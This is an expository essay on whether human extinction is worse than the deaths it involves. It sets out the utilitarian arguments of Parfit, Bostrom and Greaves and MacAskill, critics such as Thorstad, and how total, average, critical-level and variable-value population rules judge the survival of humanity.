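# Is preventing extinction worth more than the lives it saves? The utilitarian case and its critics

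## Extinction, survival and the value of a life

Human extinction is the death of all humans with no human descendants left. Almost everyone agrees that it would be terrible, if only because of the suffering and the deaths. Philosophers disagree about how much worse, if at all, its finality makes it. Many utilitarians, who judge outcomes by how well lives go, think the finality is by far the worst part, because it rules out all the lives that would have come later. Some critics reply that never existing harms nobody, and others doubt that the later lives would be good.

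The best-known statement of the utilitarian idea comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two, and survey results reported by the British Psychological Society support his prediction. He disagreed with that view, believing that the difference between the last two was "very much greater".

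Parfit thought the second step was worse because of how long humanity could last. Judged by deaths alone, the first step would be far worse. With about 8 billion people alive, going from peace to the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion, and going from there to extinction would kill the remaining 80 million. But those 80 million survivors could have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable, which is at least another billion years. Civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, five thousand years of civilization would take up less than half a second.

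The argument depends on those survivors recovering. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns describes a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but never rebuild the population, and doubts that this would comfort anyone who worries about extinction. Philosophers call extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys most of the future's potential value, an existential catastrophe. A war that killed 99% of people and allowed no recovery would probably be one, and most of Parfit's second gap would then disappear.

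### Two losses

In an extinction by war, people now alive die and everyone who would have followed them never exists. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) separates these two losses by imagining two people who are asked whether it would be bad if a pandemic caused our extinction. Both say yes. One has in mind only the suffering and the 8 billion lives cut short. The other shares that concern but thinks the absence of future people might be by far the worst thing about extinction. Torres calls the process Going Extinct and the condition that follows it Being Extinct, a distinction much like the one between dying and being dead.

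If the two people each graphed the badness of the situation against the number of deaths, they would draw the same rising line until the last person dies. At that point, the first person's line would go flat, while the second person's would rise sharply.

A case in which nobody dies early isolates the second loss. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave one in the nineteenth century, while discussing celibacy in *The Methods of Ethics*. Common sense permits celibacy because nobody expects everyone to take it up. If everyone did refuse to have children, Sidgwick thought, a utilitarian would have to call it the greatest crime conceivable. Parfit cites him as saying this about the destruction of mankind, but in Sidgwick's example people only decline to reproduce.

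### Utilitarianism, welfare and expected value

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness on the whole, counting everyone it affects. Sidgwick took "everyone" to include any being that can feel pleasure or pain, and thought it arbitrary to leave out other animals. Recent writers more often speak of welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it. This term leaves open whether anything besides happiness makes a life good.

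Adding up welfare requires a scale with a zero point, which separates lives worth living, above it, from lives not worth living, below it. A life at zero is no better or worse for the being who lives it than no life.

Suppose three people live on an island, and their lifetime welfare is 40, 30 and −10, for a total of 60. A doctor has a drug with a 0.8 chance of raising the third islander's lifetime welfare to 20, which would bring the total to 90, and a 0.2 chance of a side effect that would lower it to −60, which would bring the total to 10. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Giving the drug has an expected value of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74, which is more than 60, so a utilitarian who goes by expected value would give it. If the chance of the side effect were 0.4, the expected value would be 58, and the same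 utilitarian would not give the drug.

The example is easy because the same three people exist whatever the doctor does. Suppose instead that a fourth islander could come into existence, with welfare of 20. Would that make the outcome better by 20, or would it be no improvement because nobody would have missed out if the islander had never existed? Answering this requires a population axiology, a rule for ranking outcomes that differ in who exists and how many exist. Utilitarians disagree about which rule is right.

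The philosopher Jonathan Glover devised a case that puts this question to a whole species. Everyone alive can take a pill that makes their own life as good as it can be and also makes them infertile. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, sets it out with welfare numbers like these:

| | Many refuse the pill | Everyone takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 | 10 |
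| Later people | 10 | never exist |

The pill is better for everyone who is alive to take it. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who considers extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes, still thinks that taking it would make things worse. He argues that the reason must lie with the people who could have had good lives and now will never exist. Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter morally, but she argues that McMahan has not ruled out the view that they matter and yet their never existing does not count against an outcome.

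The table also assumes that the last generation would be content, which may well be false. Torres (2025) argues in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that people who knew their species was ending could feel a despair that no ordinary disaster brings, because they could not tell each other that it was not the end of the world. Living people would bear that suffering, so it belongs with the first loss, even though the thought of the second loss causes it.

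### Which two worlds to compare

It is surprisingly easy to ask whether extinction would be bad without saying what it would be worse than. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, fixes the comparison by taking two possible worlds, each of them a complete history of everything, that share the actual world's past. In one of them humans die out at or before some date *t*. In the other they do not. Nobody knows how either history would continue, so the simplest approach compares expected values. Writing V for the value of a world, the quantity of interest is

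E[V | humans survive past *t*] − E[V | humans die out by *t*].

If the expected value of survival is positive, survival is a better prospect than extinction. Mogensen treats survival as a gamble that could go well or very badly, and leaves open whether expected value is the right way to judge it.

The two worlds share a past, so comparing them has no bearing on whether human history has been worth it so far. Schopenhauer thought it would have been better if the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon. Someone could agree with him and still think that, now that life exists, it would be better for humanity to continue.

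Supposing that humans survive until *t* leaves open how long they survive afterwards, so even a date in the next century is compatible with a future of a billion years. Mogensen gives reasons for choosing a fairly near date. People now have more control over survival in the near term than in the distant future, and the present may be unusually dangerous, since humans have acquired the means to destroy themselves before developing the wisdom and institutions to live safely with them.

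The second world, in which humans survive, should remove the cause of extinction as completely as possible and leave the rest of history unchanged. Mogensen rejects the alternative, in which the same disaster strikes but fails to kill everyone, using McMahan's example of a young woman who steps off the kerb in front of a bus and is killed. If we compare her death with a world in which the bus still hits her and she dies of her injuries a few weeks later, her death hardly looks tragic, which is absurd. The sensible comparison is with a day on which the bus doesn't hit her. Some causes of extinction are harder to remove in this way than others. A future with no further global warming, for instance, would depart too far from actual history.

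Parfit's second gap is the difference between the death of nearly everyone and the death of everyone. It isolates the loss of the future almost perfectly, because moving from the first outcome to the second adds only 80 million deaths. Mogensen's comparison is closer to one between peace and the war that kills everyone, so it includes both the deaths and the lost future in full. Someone who gives no weight to that future will find Parfit's second gap fairly small and Mogensen's difference enormous.

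### What dies out

Mogensen's comparison includes every being whose interests matter in their own right, whatever its species. A future that went well for humans but dreadfully for the animals they kept could therefore be worse than one without humans. But the comparison concerns only human extinction, which other conscious life could survive. An engineered pandemic is the clearest case. Pathogens cross less easily between species that are genetically far apart, so crows and octopuses would presumably survive most such pandemics. The philosopher Toby Ord attributes a fifth of the total risk he sees this century to engineered pandemics.

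The word "human" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include successors of another species and even conscious machines. Torres objects that, under this definition, two people can agree that we should avoid human extinction even though one wants to keep *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it.

Finneron-Burns considers the opposite cases, in which the species survives but humanity arguably does not. In one, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, and with it science, art and complex language. In another, every human life is wretched. She proposes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so it would end in both cases, and also if machines replaced us and did everything we do. This definition includes much of what people value about humanity, and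 someone who wants to ask whether a wretched human future would be better than none may prefer one that does not. The choice of definition matters less for a date *t* in the near future because, as Mogensen points out, humanity and *Homo sapiens* would then probably end together on any of the more concrete definitions.

### Three families of position

Torres sorts the answers into three groups, according to what they imply about the moment after the last death.

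People who hold equivalence views think extinction is exactly as bad as the dying it involves. Torres lists Jan Narveson and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns as holding such views and, with some qualifications, accepts one too. People with these views would see nothing bad in extinction if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered for it. They can still take extinction by war or disease very seriously, since no other catastrophe could kill as many people. They may disagree about whether an instant, painless extinction would be bad, because some philosophers doubt that death harms the person who dies.

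On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad. Sidgwick, Parfit and Bostrom take this view, as did Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage in 2013, when they wrote that the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations. (Singer seems to have since moved away from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.) The further loss could be of something other than welfare. Hans Jonas thought that humans were the only beings we know of who can take moral responsibility for what they do, and that morality would disappear with them. Someone could also hold a further-loss view and think the extra badness modest beside 8 billion deaths.

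Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humans no longer existed. David Benatar, the nineteenth-century German pessimists Philipp Mainländer and Eduard von Hartmann, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement all take this position, some because of the suffering in human life and others because of what humans do to other living things. Very few favour killing anyone, and Benatar accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. Most would call a pandemic that killed everyone horrific but still consider the empty world after it an improvement. They don't have to consider that world good. Simon Knutsson, for example, thinks an empty world is the best one possible but declines to call it good.

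Roberts makes a similar three-way division, but only for the case in which the later people would all be happy and their existence would make nobody else worse off. She holds that extinction would then be neither better nor worse, provided that no available alternative would have been better still for those later people. An antinatalist, in her scheme, must think that even those happy lives would make the world worse. Many of Torres's pro-extinctionists need not go that far, because they expect a great deal of misery or of damage to other species.

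Utilitarians do not all belong to the same group. Narveson, for example, denies that there is any duty to keep the species going. A utilitarian who adds up all welfare will side with Parfit if the future looks good, and with the pro-extinctionists if it looks bad enough. Sidgwick's remark about the greatest crime had a similar condition, since it rested on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who edited a modern version of the text, thinks this a blunder and the comparison with animals irrelevant. But it would be relevant if other animals took the place of humans. Parfit also grew cautious. In 2011, in the last book he published in his lifetime, he asked whether the good in human history would outweigh the bad, and said only that our descendants might make the future very good.

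## Counting future lives

If a utilitarian adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, the value of making extinction less likely is the product of three numbers:

number of future lives × their average welfare × increase in the chance of survival.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, worked through a version that ignores space travel. Like Parfit, he supposed that the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years, and he thought that at least a billion people at a time could live on it sustainably. A billion years is 10 million centuries, so if each life lasts about a century, the Earth has room for 10^16 more lives (a 1 followed by 16 zeros, or ten million billion). Now suppose that someone can cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, which is one chance in 100 million. The expected gain is

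10^16 × 1/100,000,000 = 10^8, or 100 million lives.

The cut is absolute, so it would lower a risk of, for example, 10% to 9.999999%. Nobody could detect such a change, yet by this calculation it is worth as much as 100 million lives.

Bostrom counts whole lives, so welfare does not appear in the sum. He assumes that a life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. Someone with an equivalence view would reject the last assumption and follow the argument no further. The sum also depends on a future saved now running its full billion years, although later dangers could still cut it short.

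### Beyond the Earth

Bostrom regards 10^16 as his most conservative estimate. The number would be far higher if humans settled other planets or built habitats in space, or if some of our successors were digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) think the leading theories of mind support the idea, and that it would be overconfident to rule out either space settlement or digital minds.

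Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, which holds that what we do today matters above all for its effects on the far future. Their population figures come from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). Newberry estimated how many people each region could support in a century and how long a civilization there might last, then multiplied the two. For comparison, about 100 billion people have lived so far.

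| Where people live | Future lives if all are biological | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |

Newberry assumes that the Earth will have roughly 10 billion lives per century for a million years, which is within the usual lifespan of a mammal species. He assumes ten times as many people as Bostrom but a future a thousandth as long, so his total is a hundred times smaller.

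For the Solar System, Newberry scales up the population in proportion to the available power, and the Sun puts out about two billion times as much as the Earth receives from it. He assumes an average duration of 2.5 billion years, halfway between almost nothing and the five billion years for which the Sun will keep shining much as it does now. For the Milky Way, he multiplies again by the number of stars, at least 100 billion, and allows 2.5 trillion years. He seems to have made a mistake here. He estimates 10^19 lives per century for the Solar System, and 100 billion times that is 10^30, but he gives 10^25, which Greaves and MacAskill repeat. On his own assumptions, the biological figure for the Milky Way should be about 100,000 times larger.

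He estimates the number of digital minds by assuming that each would use about 20 watts, roughly as much as a human brain, and that 1% of the available sunlight would go to running them. Those assumptions alone multiply the Earth's capacity by about 10,000.

Bostrom estimates that the region our descendants could ever reach, which includes many other galaxies, could support 10^34 years of biological human life, or about 10^32 lives. This is fewer than Newberry estimates for the Milky Way, because Bostrom assumes that people live only on naturally habitable planets. He assumes one such planet for every thousand stars, with a billion inhabitants for a billion years. Newberry assumes that people can build their own habitats and use a star's entire energy output.

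Bostrom's figure rises to 10^52 lives of ordinary length if it includes emulations, which are human minds copied into computers. Giving this estimate only a 1% chance of being right, he concludes that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His inputs give 10^30 lives (10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20), which is ten billion times more than the 10^20 he states. Strangely, an error of this size makes no difference to the conclusion. Some philosophers take results like this as a reason to ignore such tiny probabilities when deciding what to do.

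### Why safety matters more than speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers what is lost by delay in reaching the stars. Stars are burning now, and most of their energy goes unused. If a later civilization could have used that energy to support good lives, each year of delay means fewer such lives.

He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about 10^13 stars. If each star could sustain 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. The loss would be greater if computers simulated people. A star might power 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could run 10^25 simulated people. That would mean losing about 10^29 potential lives per second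 of delay.

Bostrom concluded from this that improving the chance of reaching such a future matters more than developing technology quickly to reach it sooner. Suppose that a settled future would last a billion years and be equally good in every one of them. Starting it 10 million years late would lose 1% of its value, as much as raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would gain. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom says that a one-percentage-point increase in that chance is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

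This comparison depends on how long the future would last, not on the number of people per star, which multiplies both sides equally. The delays we could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades, and a ten-year delay loses only one part in 100 million of a billion-year future. A utilitarian of Bostrom's kind should therefore accept a ten-year delay in return for any cut in risk larger than the one in the Earth-only calculation.

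Bostrom advised such utilitarians to minimize existential risk. In 2013 he restated this as a rule of thumb called maxipok, "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", where any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe counts as OK. He would not count it as OK if humanity survived for a billion years but never developed much beyond its present technology.

Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost through delay, but many later writers use it to mean the loss that extinction would cause. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a reference page on the term, gives several examples.

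### If humans never leave the Earth

Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on the expected number of future people, which can be far larger than the most likely number. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us would only halve the expected number. A small chance of a huge population can have a much greater effect. If the baseline is 10 billion lives per century for a million years, adding a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years raises the expected number about a hundredfold.

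The largest scenario that someone takes even slightly seriously therefore tends to determine the expected total. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10^32 expected lives, and dividing the remaining 99.99% differently among smaller futures hardly changes the result. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate must be at least 10^24. Because some readers may not want the whole case to rest on speculation about galaxies, they repeat their calculations with 10^18 and 10^14.

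The last figure assumes no chance of space settlement or digital minds. Newberry's million years is one way to reach it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the Greaves and MacAskill paper reaches it with only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years on Earth, with 10 billion lives in each century.

Greaves and MacAskill then estimate how many future lives $100 would add, or what number of lives would be of equal value, if a society spent it in three different ways:

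| Spending | 10^24 expected lives | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The benchmark is bednets against malaria, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. All three kinds of spending do better than bednets on the first two estimates, by a wide margin on the first. On the third, asteroid detection does far worse than bednets and pandemic work slightly worse, while AI work still does better by a factor of 4,000.

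That lead comes from the third number in the product, the change in the chance of survival. The asteroid estimate combines survey costs and a calculated chance of impact with assumptions about how deadly an impact would be and how much preparation would help. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence. They put the chance of a catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, which they consider highly conservative, and estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. If their estimate of what the money achieves were 10,000 times too high, spending it on bednets would do more good.

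The Earth-only future is still large enough to support the argument, but only if there is a fairly cheap way to reduce the risk. With 10^24 future lives, almost any reduction in the risk would be enough.

### How many people there could be, and how many there will be

All these estimates describe how many people a place could support. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that populations need not grow that large. Rich countries could feed far more children than they have, yet their birth rates have been below replacement level for decades.

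In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) argue that low birth rates could make the number of future lives far smaller than in a calculation by MacAskill. He multiplied 10 billion people by 500 million years on Earth, which gives 5 × 10^16 future lives if each lasts a century. Geruso and Spears ask what would happen if birth rates everywhere settled at 1.66 children per woman, the American figure for 2020. Births would fall from about 140 million a year in 2022 to 20 million by 2350, and fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. They count about 120 billion births so far, so about four-fifths of all human births would already have happened.

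If 30 billion lives are still to come, Bostrom's one-in-100-million cut in extinction risk would be worth 300 expected lives, compared with his estimate of 100 million. The exact birth rate makes little difference to this result. It is still in the hundreds at 1.8 children per woman, and in the tens at 1.0.

Geruso and Spears describe what follows if low birth rates persist, without predicting that the decline will continue to the last couple. They cite a forecast that gives a 90% chance of below-replacement fertility until 2300, but an expected value also has to include the other 10%. If, pessimistically, there is a 90% chance of only 30 billion more lives and a 10% chance of Bostrom's 10^16, the expected number is still about 10^15, a tenth of his figure. Only someone almost certain that birth rates will never recover could put the expected number near 30 billion.

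Thorstad disputes the usual reasons for expecting a recovery. Groups with many children might come to make up most of the population, but birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and their descendants may not want large families. Washing machines, fertility treatment and shorter working hours have all made it easier to have children, yet people have kept having fewer. These are good reasons to doubt that a recovery is likely, but they don't come close to showing that it won't happen in the next million years.

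He makes a similar point about space. Optimistic models have settlers spreading at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad thinks they would more plausibly stay on each new planet until it became crowded, perhaps for a thousand years. With stars about five light-years apart, expansion would be 20 times slower, and the volume of space settled by any given date would be 8,000 times smaller. This correction is still small compared with the gap between the Earth and the Milky Way in Newberry's estimates, which is a factor of 10^22. Thorstad's case is stronger when he combines such corrections with others, especially the risk of extinction in later centuries.

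Geruso and Spears worry that depopulation could also make extinction more likely, because a few million or a few hundred million people could die out in a disaster that a larger population would survive.

### An example with smaller numbers

A number like 10^24 is hard to reason about, so the following example uses invented numbers small enough to work with by hand. Only the figure of 100 billion past and present people is close to a real estimate.

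| | Number of lives | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past and present people | 100 billion | 10 on average | 1,000 billion |
| Later people with good lives | 990 billion | 10 | 9,900 billion |
| Later people with terrible lives | 10 billion | −190 | −1,900 billion |

The 1,000 billion later people, whose average welfare is 8, exist only if humanity survives. To isolate the loss of the future, suppose extinction would not change the lives of past and present people. Survival then raises total welfare from 1,900 billion to 9,900 billion units, a gain of 8,000 billion.

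A one-in-100-million increase in the chance of survival would be worth 80,000 units here, the same as 8,000 lives at a welfare of 10. With ten times as many later people, in the same proportions, it would be worth ten times as much. Changing the number of people in this way affects the size of the result but cannot turn a gain into a loss.

Lower welfare among future people could cancel the value of survival or make it negative. In the example, one later person in a hundred has a terrible life. If it were five in a hundred, the good lives would add 9,500 billion and the terrible ones would subtract 9,500 billion, so survival would add nothing. If the share were any higher, survival would make things worse. Bostrom thought it a modest assumption that future lives would be worth living, since people commonly suppose that most lives already are, and a civilization able to settle the supercluster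 could surely provide the minimum for a decent life.

Others have been less sure, and large numbers of future lives increase the potential harm as well as the potential benefit. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that, for someone who adds up welfare, nearly all the expected value and nearly all the expected disvalue of a future with humanity lie in scenarios where our descendants settle space.

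## Total, average and critical-level rules for adding up lives

The gain of 8,000 billion units in the running example came from adding up everyone's welfare. The same future would be worse than extinction under some other ways of combining people's welfare.

Let N be the number of people who ever live, including those who have already died, and A their average lifetime welfare. Four common rules are:

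| Rule | Value of an outcome |
|---|---|
| Total | N × A |
| Average | A |
| Critical-level | N × (A − c) |
| Variable-value | g(N) × A |

On the total rule, or total view, an extra life adds exactly its own welfare. On the average rule, an extra life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above the average. A critical-level rule subtracts a fixed amount *c* from the welfare of every life, so an extra life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above *c*. A variable-value rule multiplies average welfare by g(N), which rises with the number of people but flattens out towards a ceiling, so each extra life adds less as numbers grow. Greaves's *Population axiology* presents this rule as a compromise, close to the total rule when few people exist and to the average rule when there are very many.

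All four rules rank two outcomes in the same order if both contain the same number of people. They can disagree about extinction and survival because those outcomes contain different numbers of people.

In the example, if humanity goes extinct, there are 100 billion lives with an average welfare of 10. If it survives, there are 1,100 billion, with a total welfare of 1,000 + 9,900 − 1,900 = 9,000 billion units and an average of about 8.2. For the variable-value rule, a simple choice of g(N) is N × M/(N + M), where M is the ceiling. If M is 100 billion, then 100 billion people count as 50 billion, and 1,100 billion people count as about 92 billion.

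| Rule | Humans die out | Humans survive | Effect of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 billion | 9,000 billion | +8,000 billion |
| Average | 10 | 8.2 | −1.8 |
| Critical level of 5 | 500 billion | 3,500 billion | +3,000 billion |
| Critical level of 9 | 100 billion | −900 billion | −1,000 billion |
| Variable value, ceiling of 100 billion | 500 billion | 750 billion | +250 billion |
| Variable value, ceiling of 10 billion | 91 billion | 81 billion | −10 billion |

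Only the signs can be compared between rows, because the rules measure value on different scales. The critical-level verdict changes sign when *c* reaches 8, the average welfare of the later people. The variable-value verdict changes when the ceiling falls below 25 billion.

### The total rule and drab futures

The total rule gives the simplest account of why extinction would be so bad. Every further good life improves the outcome by the same amount, however many people have already lived. But the rule also implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit pictured lives without suffering in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. In the example, the 1,000 billion later people have as much total welfare as 80,000 billion people with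 a welfare of 0.1 each, so a future with more than 80,000 billion people at that level would be better.

*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) describes a version that is harder to accept, the very repugnant conclusion. The larger population now also includes any number of people in agony, and it is still better under the total rule if it has enough barely good lives. If each barely good life has a welfare of 0.1, it takes 1,900 of them to make up for one of the example's terrible lives.

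Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer argue that our reaction against it comes from biases, such as our inability to imagine very large numbers. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 other philosophers and economists agreed on the weaker claim that a theory may imply the conclusion and still be adequate. Some of them think the conclusion is true and others are unsure.

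Utilitarians can also keep adding up welfare and avoid the conclusion by measuring it on two scales, one for higher goods such as autonomy and understanding and one for simple pleasures. Simple pleasures count only to break ties in higher goods, so no number of muzak-and-potatoes lives could match a single life with some of the higher goods. Mogensen points out that some human lives might then be good enough to justify any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living. But on the simplest version, a tiny amount of a higher good would outweigh any amount of simple pleasure.

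The repugnant conclusion compares two populated futures, whereas extinction leaves no later people. Someone can reject the conclusion and still think that a trillion good lives would be better than none. The conclusion does matter to the case against extinction if the future is likely to contain many people with drab lives, or if human survival reduces the number of wild animals. Mogensen notes that if those animals have lives barely worth living, the total rule could favour a great many of them over a smaller number of flourishing humans.

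Even the total rule does not treat extinction as the worst option in every case. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that large enough gains to people now alive could make up for the loss of the future under either the total or the average rule. In the paper's example, the 8 billion people alive today would each need to gain 1,000 units, a hundred times the welfare of a good life. Such an offset is possible in principle but has little bearing on any real catastrophe.

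### Averages and the distant past

The average rule avoids the repugnant conclusion because extra people cannot make up for a lower average. But it also implies that adding good lives can make an outcome worse just because they are slightly less good than others. If all 1,000 billion later people had a welfare of 9.9, the average would still fall, and the rule would rank extinction as better. This conflicts with the mere addition principle, which holds that adding people with lives worth living, without affecting anyone else, cannot make an outcome worse.

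The example's average covers only humans. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. They assume that 100 billion were alive at any time and that a tenth of them died each year for 66 million years. Weighting each animal by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces the figure to about 10^13, still a hundred times the number of humans so far. If the average includes these animals and their average welfare was about zero, which Tarsney and Thomas find plausible, survival would raise the average from 0.10 to 0.81. The average rule would then favour survival, even though the human future is the same as before.

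They prove a general result that explains this reversal. When the background population (the lives our choice does not affect) is large enough, the average rule behaves like a critical-level rule with *c* equal to the background average. With only humans in the background, *c* is about 10, so adding later people with an average of 8 makes the outcome worse. With the animals included, *c* is close to zero, so adding the same people makes it better.

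A large background population also makes survival matter much more on the average rule. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion present people with a welfare of 1, a 50% risk of catastrophe, and 10^17 future people with a welfare of 2 if it is avoided. Suppose we could cut the risk by one in a billion. If nobody else had ever lived, the average rule would allow us to give up at most 0.0000002% of present people's welfare for this. With 10^13 background lives with zero welfare, it would allow 0.0004%. With 10^20, a cautious estimate of the number of past vertebrates, it would allow 2%, the same as the total rule.

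It seems absurd that the value of our survival should depend on how well Cretaceous mammals lived, or on the welfare of aliens we could never reach. Tarsney and Thomas show what can go wrong with the natural reply, which is to count only those whom our choices could still affect. Suppose Ann and Ben both follow this restricted rule, and Ann chooses first. She must create either one person with welfare 0, who will be dead when Ben chooses, or one person with welfare −1, who will live later. Ben must then create either three people with welfare 5 each or one person with welfare 6.

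If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben will ignore that life and choose the single person at 6, for an average of 3 from Ann's point of view. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to count that life, and he will choose the three people at 5 because this gives an average of 3.5 rather than 2.5. Ann therefore creates the miserable person. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, but they cannot bring about that outcome by following their rule, even though they agree about everything.

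The average rule can favour creating miserable lives even without the restriction. In a case Parfit called Hell Three, most people have lives much worse than nothing, and their children would suffer slightly less than they do. Having the children would raise the average, so under the rule people should have them. Most population ethicists take this as strong evidence against the rule.

People who are not philosophers may be less certain. When Mogensen and several colleagues showed them concrete pairs of populations, they tended to prefer adding miserable lives if it raised the average, even if the new lives were close to the worst suffering imaginable. When asked about the idea in the abstract, they rated it undesirable, with a mean of 3.31 on a scale where 1 was very bad and 4 was neutral. The study gives the average rule some support, but judgements that change with how a question is asked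 are weak evidence for any rule.

Mogensen concludes that if wild animals have had lives that were bad on average, then average and variable-value rules could favour human survival even if future human lives were not quite worth living, because those lives might still raise the average.

### Critical levels and the sadistic conclusion

A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion. If *c* is 5, a life at 0.1 counts as −4.9, so adding more such lives makes the outcome worse. The philosopher John Broome and the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson have also valued such rules because they favour long, unified lives. With *c* at 5, one life at 10 counts for more than two lives half as long at 5 each, while under the total rule they count equally.

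But adding 100 people with a welfare of 4 would now lower the value of the outcome by 100, while adding one person with a welfare of −90 would lower it by only 95. Under this rule, it is better to add the miserable person than the 100 people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this the sadistic conclusion. The rule also implies a stronger form of it: for any population, however large and wretched, there is a worse one in which everyone has a life worth living.

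The average and variable-value rules also imply the sadistic conclusion. Arrhenius gives an example using the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's version of the variable-value rule, in which g(N) is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, with one term for each person. The example starts with one person at 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of 2.71 × 34, or about 92. Adding one person at −1 instead gives 1.9 × 49.5, or about 94, so the rule prefers adding the unhappy person. Ng replies that if the terms shrink very slowly, the rule rejects good lives only in less troubling cases, where they are far below the average or the population is already huge. The rule then behaves more like the total rule, even for large populations, and comes closer to the repugnant conclusion.

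Defenders of critical levels can similarly argue that if a mediocre life makes things slightly worse, enough of them should outweigh one terrible life, just as enough small harms outweigh a large one elsewhere in utilitarian thinking. This makes the sadistic conclusion consistent, but still unattractive. Greaves describes the difficulty of choosing *c*. If it is low, the rule implies that it can be better to have a huge population with lives just above *c*, nearly as drab as Parfit's. If it is high, it can be better to add miserable people than a large number of people with fairly good lives.

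*Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* describes views that replace the single critical level with a range. On these views, adding a life within the range makes the outcome neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. A common way to extend this to whole populations is to call one outcome better only if it is better at every critical level in the range. With a range from 5 to 9, neither outcome in the example is better, since survival is better at 5 and worse at 9. This result doesn't support the view that extinction is plainly bad.

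Mogensen finds that a single positive critical level has unexpected implications for the value of the future. Most animals' lives probably fall below any level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, so a world with fewer animals would be better even if their lives were worth living. Human civilization's tendency to destroy wildlife would then hardly count against our survival. He also considers a future imagined by the economist Robin Hanson, in which copied human minds do most of the work and many copies exist for only minutes or hours. Such a future might be excellent under the total rule but could be a catastrophe under a critical-level rule, because lives that short would contain so little welfare.

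### Rules that care about distribution

All the rules so far ignore how a fixed amount of welfare is shared among a fixed number of people. Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. On the version Mogensen considers, we convert each person's welfare into a value that rises more and more slowly as welfare increases, and then add up the values. A life at −10 is then worse than a life at 10 is good, so the rule is less optimistic than the total rule about any future that contains both. On the total rule, one of the example's terrible lives cancels out 19 good ones. There are 99 good lives for each terrible one, so a prioritarian would still favour survival unless a terrible life cancelled out more than 99. (Other views give extra weight to suffering itself, rather than to people who are worse off overall.)

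Egalitarians care about gaps in welfare between people. If we measure inequality by adding up the gaps between every pair of people, each new generation will almost certainly increase it. Extinction would then be better for equality.

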